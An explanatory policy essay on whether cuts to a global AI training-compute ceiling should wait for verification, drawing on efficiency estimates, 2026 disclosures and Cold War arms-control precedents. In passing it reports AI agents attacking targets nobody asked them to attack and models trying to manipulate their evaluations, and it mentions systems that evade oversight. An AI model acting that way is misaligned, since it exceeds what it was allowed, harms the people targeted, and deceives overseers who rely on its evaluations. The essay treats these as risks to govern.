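# Tying reductions in a global AI compute cap to progress in verification

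## What a falling compute ceiling is and why it needs checking

A compute ceiling is the most computation that an agreement between states would let anyone use to train a single AI model. A ceiling meant to keep AI capability from rising has to fall over time, because developers keep learning to get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Each cut also makes cheating easier to hide, because the smallest forbidden training run then needs fewer chips. Anyone drafting a schedule of cuts must therefore decide whether each cut should wait until the parties can check that everyone is complying, or take effect on time even if the means of checking come later.

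No international ceiling of this kind is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty around one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist. Where governments have written training compute into their rules, they have mostly used it as a threshold that triggers extra requirements. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the European Union's AI Act places requirements on providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and that the United States' AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ to identify "controlled models". A developer may exceed either threshold if it meets the requirements that then apply. Such thresholds also tend to rise over time, whereas the ceiling discussed here would fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks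 trends in AI, projects that a fixed threshold will capture a large number of models, so regulators will have to oversee them all or raise the threshold.

### Operations, chips and checking

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. These totals are too large to picture, so it helps to express them as a number of chips running for a number of days. The usual reference chip is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A mix of chips with the computing power of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

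The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about twelve days, or 10,000 of them a little under four months. The 16 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would need 200 years. MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run at the same rates would cost around a hundred million.

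Although the worry is what a finished model can do, MIRI argues for limiting computation because nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds a reason for acting early: a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are easy to copy, and no one can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

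Verification covers all the ways parties check on one another: declarations, inspections, chip tracking, monitoring and intelligence. Scher and colleagues propose that states locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and then monitor how the chips are used. They think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. Much of the verification equipment is still at the prototype stage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.

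### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It improves when developers find better training methods or better data, so "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading label. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea through "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency has tripled since then, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

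Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year. After t years, a run of C operations has an effective compute of C × gᵗ. Call the starting ceiling C₀. For effective compute at the ceiling to stay at C₀, the ceiling has to follow

ceiling(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

A fall by a factor of R takes ln R / ln g years. A fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of 100, which takes 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6.

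If the ceiling stays at 10²⁶ FLOP while efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after two years a developer working at the limit gets what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start for g = 3, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for g = 6. Each month that a cut is postponed, the effective compute available under the ceiling grows by about 10% at the slower rate and 16% at the faster one.

The formula gives only the break-even path, on which the best permitted model gets no better. To push capability below its starting level, negotiators would have to cut the ceiling faster. They could also try to lower g, and Barnett and Scher et al. both pair the ceiling with restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some such restriction is probably unavoidable if restraint is to last more than a few months. If efficiency keeps improving without limit, a single consumer graphics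 card could eventually train a dangerous model, and no compute ceiling would then be enforceable.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The whole schedule hangs on g, and nobody knows g well. The most careful recent estimate is about sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their first problem was that individual benchmarks go stale within a year or two, as models start getting everything right. So they took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them all to one scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

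C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models met this condition, and their average k was 0.168. This value was then used to calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

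The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using the first LLaMA family alone gives a g of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the figure of 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for g runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

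Older estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which cluster around a factor of three or four per year. One is a guess from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The best-known estimate, a factor of three, is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and concerns pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other end. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× per year, and the median is 16×. MIRI expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. These lines often run through only a few points, and developers who tune their models to benchmarks will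 make progress look faster than it is. But catch-up progress is the right quantity for a treaty, because a ceiling exists to keep some known level of capability out of reach. The ceiling becomes less effective as the compute needed to reach that level falls, and catch-up progress measures that fall.

Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Post-training is all training after pre-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and its successes are reinforced. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and one of the standard statistical methods wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given moment. The table shows how a schedule would change under the different estimates.

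| g (yearly growth in efficiency) | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's 80% interval | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | Older estimates for pre-training | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Best guess of Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | Expectation of MIRI | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's 80% interval | 0.6 | 1.2 |

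A drafter who writes fixed dates into a treaty assumes that one row of this table is correct. Suppose the drafter assumes a g of 3 and the true value is 10. After two years the ceiling is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it should be 10²⁴, eleven times too high. If the drafter instead assumes too high a g, people lose useful AI for no gain in safety, and inspectors have to police a low ceiling years before it is needed.

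A ceiling may slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the extrapolated gains in efficiency (measured in logarithms) to two changes: the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works like this, developers who cannot scale up will stop getting much of the gain, and cuts based on the formula above will be faster than necessary.

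Planning on that would be rash. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the curves to 10²³. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the related question of whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more chips. Davidson accepts that scale-dependence would slow this process, but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. Capability has also kept rising recently without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is a more natural explanation for this.

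### What the models of 2026 used

The firmest recent evidence on this point came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's suggestion that laboratories pace themselves by pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In it, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some had used considerably less, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

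So a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would bind very little today, since it would have permitted most of a leading company's releases this year. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread begun the next day, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov then supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since are three times as efficient, in which case a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. On those assumptions, the ceiling would block the next, larger generation but would not stop developers from matching one of this year's strongest models. An agreement meant to hold AI at its 2026 level would have to start lower, perhaps much lower.

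Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson for domestic rules. McCandlish said that the company had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ as the regulatory threshold for large developers. This threshold would determine which models are regulated but would not forbid anything.

One company's figures are not enough to establish what the others are doing, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. The 2026 evidence may also mean that estimates of g from earlier years are already too low. Radar Digital cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group, that OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Overall capability, as measured, did not show a matching speedup, and researchers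 have not agreed on why. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

The disclosure also shows why a ceiling needs verification. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed, and companies keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, responded by cutting one for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. These outsiders had access to the finished models and were studying companies that were not breaking any treaty. An error of that size is comparable to a whole year's cut under the slower estimates of g. The parties to an agreement therefore could not enforce a ceiling by estimating compute from the released models.

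### What training compute leaves out

A perfectly enforced ceiling would still miss some routes to greater capability. One is inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models get better answers by working on a problem for longer, and this extra computation doesn't count as training. Inference is also much harder to police because, as Barnett notes, a few chips are enough to run a frontier model, while training one may take 10,000 or 100,000.

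Post-training is easier to count, but a carelessly drafted ceiling could leave it out. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which had a better pre-training result, scored 137. Kaplan warns that limiting only pre-training could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A ceiling on training compute therefore has to cover both stages. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ covers both, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

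Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the most difficult case. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the sixfold figure does not include savings from distillation. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP still have technical gaps, and its proposal would allow continued use of models of any size that predate the agreement. Unless the treaty counts the teacher's computation as well as the student's, a developer could use one of those older models to train a far more capable system than the ceiling was meant to allow, without making a false declaration to the inspectors.

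## Deciding whether cuts should wait for verification

Suppose two states agree to keep every training run below 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them secretly trains a model at 10²⁶. That model uses ten times the compute its rival is allowed. Without the agreement, the rival could have matched it. Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough of its rival's restraint.

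The case for making cuts wait has four steps:

1. A secret violator gains most when everyone else complies.
2. So a state will accept a limit only if it expects to detect cheating in time to respond.
3. The lower the limit, the better the checks have to be.
4. Therefore each cut should wait until verification is good enough for it.

A drawback of making cuts wait for verification is that any party that can delay verification can also delay the cuts. So it matters a good deal whether the premises of the argument for waiting are true, and especially whether the word "only" in them is justified.

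### How well the premises hold

The safest of these claims is that a state gains most from cheating when others comply, but it assumes that the cheat wants what a secret run would produce. Wagman also argues that neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight. A government that took this danger seriously would see a secret run as a risk to itself. A cheating government also couldn't sell the resulting model openly without exposing itself, though it could use the model for cyberattacks, weapons research or building better models. Governments that doubt the danger will still be tempted to cheat, and a state can't be sure which other governments take it seriously.

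The claim about detection is weaker, because the odds of catching a cheat are only part of what makes a limit acceptable. Let B be what a state gains if both sides comply, compared with having no agreement. Let H be what it loses, again compared with having no agreement, if its rival cheats and gets away with it. Let q be the probability that this happens. The state does better with the agreement if

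(1 − q) × B > q × H, which means q < B / (B + H)

If successful cheating would harm the state nine times as much as mutual restraint would benefit it, the state needs q to be below 10%. If the harm and benefit are equal, it can accept any q below 50%. If successful cheating would do it no harm, it can sign with no verification at all. Nobody can measure the benefit (B) or the harm (H) for advanced AI, so negotiators can't use the formula to set a standard. But the formula does show that a state can have good reasons to accept poor checks, either because it badly wants the limit or because a cheat could do it little harm.

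H is also easy to overestimate. Without an agreement, the rival would train openly, with all its chips and its best engineers. A secret programme will usually be smaller and slower. The harm therefore comes from the complying state giving up models it would otherwise have had.

Lower limits need better checks because hidden chips become more valuable as the ceiling falls. Suppose a state has hidden enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. They give it nothing it couldn't do legally under a ceiling of 10²⁶, but a tenfold advantage under a ceiling of 10²⁴. H therefore rises with each cut, even before considering that smaller runs are harder to find. Checks also need to find a forbidden run before training ends, because after that it is too late to prevent the model, and the weights are easy to copy.

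A limit of zero is an exception. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Once they had destroyed them, a single such missile was proof of a violation, so inspectors didn't have to establish how many a side had kept. Similarly, a rule that closed certain data centres would be easier to check than one that let them keep running permitted work.

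A bigger gap in the argument is that it leaves out the harm done by waiting. If the cap stays fixed and efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, effective compute grows by roughly 10% to 16% a month. If verification takes long enough, the cap will permit the models the parties wanted to prevent, and B will be very small by the time the checks are ready.

### The fear of inspection without limits

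In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on principles for "general and complete disarmament", which would have abolished national armed forces except those needed to keep internal order. John McCloy negotiated for President Kennedy, and Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, negotiated for the Soviet Union. They met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September.

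Zorin complained early on that the Americans would not set time limits for the stages of disarmament or for the whole programme, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, dated 30 June. He asked why, if they could accept time limits for particular measures, they could not add them up. He feared that the United States wanted to shift attention from disarmament to isolated measures involving "control over armaments", by which he meant inspectors without reductions.

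The Soviet side did not reject verification as such. On 27 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, argued to McCloy for reductions in stages with corresponding verification, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). In September the two governments agreed on a joint statement, which they sent to the United Nations. Under it, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and would supply troops for a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit. The parties would move to the next stage only after a review had shown that they had carried out and verified the previous one, and that any extra verification the next one required was ready to operate. This is very nearly the modern proposal to make cuts wait for verification.

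The Americans and Soviets disagreed over one sentence of their joint statement, in which the Americans wanted verification to confirm that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviets would let inspectors watch weapons being scrapped, but not count the weapons that remained. To save the statement, the American negotiator, McCloy, removed the sentence and restated it in a separate letter. His Soviet counterpart, Zorin, replied the same day that such control would amount to legalised espionage.

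Both men had a point. An inspector who watches a state scrap a hundred bombers doesn't learn how many it has left or whether it is building more. But a full inventory of the remaining weapons is also a list of targets, and the Soviet Union was weaker than many Americans believed. An American intelligence estimate finished that week put its intercontinental missile force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The Americans built on the principles in a draft treaty the following year, but the two sides never agreed on the sentence, and general disarmament never began.

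A compute ceiling requires the kind of verification the Americans wanted in this dispute. When a ceiling drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody has to scrap any chips. The chips stay in place and continue doing permitted work, so the inspectors' sole task is to establish what the retained chips are doing. Zorin's more limited approach of watching just the destruction would work only if the parties made their cuts by decommissioning chips.

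Zorin's worry also applies to data centres, which hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and, in some cases, military work. An inspector who took home efficient training methods could weaken the cap, because a given capability would then take less compute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes US–China discussion of AI safety as vulnerable to concerns about access, verification, security and relative advantage. The negotiators of 1961 had no technical answer to this worry, but there may be one now. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points to computing hardware that could attest cryptographically to how its owner had used it, without disclosing the details of the training process. If that works, the parties could check retained chips while learning much less about what else the data centres hold.

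Another danger of putting verification first is that a party content with the status quo can always ask for slightly better checks. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States came down to seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The United States argued that a state could conceal underground explosions below five kilotons, but advances in seismology had made its insistence on inspections look unwarranted. On the American side, McCloy judged in April 1961 that the Soviet negotiators in Geneva meant to avoid a prompt agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Honest disagreement about inspections is hard to distinguish from stalling, and a rule that makes limits wait for verification rewards stalling.

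The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection. The parties banned the tests they could already monitor from outside, which fits the argument for waiting. They also kept testing underground until the early 1990s, though a later treaty limited the size of the explosions.

### Limits that came before inspection

States have sometimes accepted limits with little or no agreed verification. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of control posts to detect nuclear explosions, but nobody ever built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing anyway that November, without a treaty, and each relied on its own seismographs and air sampling to watch the others. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing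 but promised to give notice first. The moratorium held until the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. Between 1 September and the end of the year, the Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks of the first Soviet test.

Three nuclear powers accepted a complete halt to testing when the means of checking it were poor, so states do not always require good verification before they agree to strict limits. But the halt was easy to undo, and the parties gave up little because they had just finished large series of tests. How the halt ended matters more for AI. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing and then did so openly, which better detection of explosions would not have prevented. A party to a compute agreement could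 likewise accumulate chips for permitted uses, give notice, and start a forbidden training run the next day.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons on its own in 1969 because it had decided they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments got a detailed picture only after a senior scientist from the programme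 defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This is the most damaging case for the argument that limits should come before verification. States readily signed a total ban without inspection, and the Soviet Union violated it on an industrial scale for most of two decades. The United States could accept the risk of signing because H was small. Its nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack whether or not the Soviets cheated. It's hard to see what would similarly protect a state that stayed below the compute cap while its rival secretly trained a much more capable AI system.

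The most encouraging example of cuts made without verification is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar measures. Both countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty or agreed inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised, and without inspections nobody could settle the matter.

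Bush had reasons to want these cuts even if Moscow kept only part of its promise. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its short-range warheads were spread across several republics, where they might go missing. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range weapons. The START treaty, signed that July, limited those weapons and did provide for inspections. Cheating on the short-range ones could therefore hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

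The claim that states will sign only limits they can verify is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that states accept unverified limits when cheating can't hurt them much, when they can quickly reverse the limit, or when they want it regardless of what the other side does. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but in none of them did a government knowingly give up, for the long term and on trust alone, something it believed would decide its contest with a rival. American officials, at least, speak of advanced AI in roughly those terms.

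### What companies and researchers now propose

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. That wording is weaker than a promise, and a company cannot bind its government. But the statement, like the argument for waiting, makes one side's restraint depend on proof of the other's.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. In it, staff of the major AI developers asked for US government support. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the tools the signatories wanted could let the United States and China slow down together without naively trusting each other. People can support that request whether they want verification or limits to come first, since even a limit that comes first will eventually need checking.

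By September, Anthropic's chief executive had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems are increasingly building their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. Pacing, as he uses the term, means taking the time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training.

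Amodei's plan starts with each company giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard verification is. These steps need not happen strictly in order. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment, and Anthropic has committed to admitting them whether or not others do.

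Anthropic is offering inspection before anyone has agreed on a limit, which Zorin refused to do. Anthropic can accept this exposure more easily because its inspectors would be an independent evaluation group, not a hostile intelligence service. Wagman objects that evaluators inside a company solve the problem within the laboratory but not between rival states.

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified kinds of AI development. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual rise in the use of computing power. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the sensible choice.

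Wagman's trigger can conflict with a rule that makes cuts wait for verification. If the warning signs appear before verification is ready, the trigger calls for an immediate brake, but the waiting rule would delay it. A treaty containing both would have to specify which prevails, because leaving this unstated would favour whichever party wanted to keep training.

Better verification may also fail to produce a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If they are right about China, Beijing would reject a ceiling that froze an American lead, however good the inspections were. But a government threatened with throttling is likely to be more suspicious of foreign inspectors.

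On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Western and Chinese researchers. It argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. The paper proposes turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary ways of doing so, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the researchers call for further testing and for research and development that both countries trust. They present this as preparation for more capable AI systems that may need more ambitious measures. Joint development would also partly answer Zorin's objection, because a state has less reason to fear equipment that its own engineers helped to design.

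Others give more weight to time. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that AI control lacks time more than anything else, and that the United States and China could begin to create more of it at that meeting.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The summit produced much less than that. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, with AI as the seventh item. The two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly the same wording from the White House, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence",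 the Trump administration's preferred term.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

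Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but its report does not mention a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of working out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026), but at the same gathering he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China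 Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Neither government has announced a limit on training compute, a right of inspection or a duty to declare chips as a result of these talks. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue with no commitment to slow AI development. The incident channel could one day be used to ask about a suspicious training run, and exchanges on testing might get the two countries' experts used to working together. For now, the restrictions on compute between them are those Washington imposes on China. The US Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said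 American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Choosing the order

A drafter can decide separately for each cut whether it should wait for verification. The decision depends on how much an undetected violation would hurt the parties that comply, whether they could already detect a violation, and how much harm a delay would do.

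| Situation | Order | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating would bring a large advantage, the parties could easily miss it, and the current ceiling still keeps dangerous models out of reach | The cut waits for verification | Underground tests, left out of the 1963 test ban |
| The parties could already detect a serious violation, or could quickly reverse the limit, or would want it even if a rival cheated | The limit comes first | The 1958 moratorium and the 1991 initiatives |
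| Cheating and delay are both dangerous, or each side fears making the first concession | Limits and inspection advance together in small steps | The 1961 principles, which nobody put into practice |

An opening ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP belongs in the second row. Exceeding it in one run takes roughly 10,000 H100s for nearly four months, which is difficult to hide, and most of Anthropic's releases this year would have been legal under it. Parties could adopt this ceiling before agreeing on inspections, though they shouldn't expect much safety from it. A cut to 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to verify, since 16 chips could reach that level in two years. Promising that cut without some way to find small hidden clusters would repeat the mistake of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

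The cuts in between have to proceed in step with verification. Each side would open some of its data centres when a modest cut took effect, and the next cut would follow once inspectors had shown they could work there. The side that fears espionage would get a reduction in return for access, and the side that fears cheating would not have to give up anything large before it had some access.

The decision is hardest when the parties could easily miss a violation and the current cap no longer protects anyone. Waiting then leaves every developer free to train a dangerous model openly. An unverified cut would restrain the parties that intend to comply and force the others into smaller, secret programmes. If the parties fear an accident with an uncontrollable system more than a rival's lead, fewer and smaller projects are better even with some cheating. But if they fear a rival's lead more, an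 unverified cut could make things worse, and a government with that fear will probably refuse it.

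## Working out how much verification a lower ceiling needs

Negotiators who want cuts to wait for verification have to decide how small a violation inspectors must be able to find before each cut. Arms controllers faced the same problem with missiles. In 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser the following year, argued that better inspection would let each side safely keep fewer weapons. So lower limits require more inspection, a relationship that specialists call the Wiesner curve.

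A hidden stockpile matters more when the permitted one is smaller. Fifty secret missiles change little if each side may keep 1,000, but they could decide a war if each side may keep only 20. In Wiesner's example, each side kept 200 missiles in hardened underground sites. An attacker whose missiles landed within a mile of the target half the time would have needed about 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of reducing the other side to ten. Inspectors wouldn't have to be very thorough to notice a build-up of that size.

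Wiesner suggested that the two sides start with 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons each and modest inspection, then reduce further as they came to trust the inspectors. He was wary of going straight to zero because physical measurements of past production could be off by 50 to 500 large weapons.

His reasoning fits in one line. Let P be the permitted stock and U the largest stock a cheat could keep without inspectors finding it. Let r be the highest ratio of hidden to permitted stock that the other side can tolerate. The agreement is safe when

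U < r × P

If P falls by a factor of ten, U must too, and only better inspection can lower it.

This holds only if the hidden stock stays the same size while the permitted stock shrinks, and if the danger depends on the ratio between them. The weapons each side keeps must also protect it, which is why Wiesner wanted missiles that could survive an attack and warned that an effective missile defence would upset the balance. He expected that countries with few weapons would have few military secrets left to guard, which would help the inspectors.

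The point about a fixed hidden stock applies well to compute, at least in the short run, because lowering a ceiling doesn't remove any hidden chips. The point about protection applies poorly, because a surviving missile deters an attack, but a legal data centre doesn't deter anyone from training a model in secret. Whether the danger depends on a ratio at all is disputed.

### From a ceiling to a number of chips

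To put numbers on the curve, negotiators need to know how many chips it takes to break a given ceiling:

chips needed = ceiling / (speed × utilisation × time)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100 doing the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming, for illustration, 40% utilisation and a run of 180 days, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 16,000 H100s.

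These values are less favorable to a cheat than the ones MIRI used to estimate that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 H100s. MIRI assumes that each chip does two and a half times as many useful operations a second, which is feasible with lower-precision arithmetic, and that the run lasts four times as long. The table gives both versions. Its last column compares the 180-day cluster with a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The stock has probably grown since, which would make the shares smaller.

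| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 180-day run at 40% utilisation | H100s for a two-year run at MIRI's speed | 180-day cluster as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 1,600 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 160 | 0.008% |
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 16 | 0.0008% |

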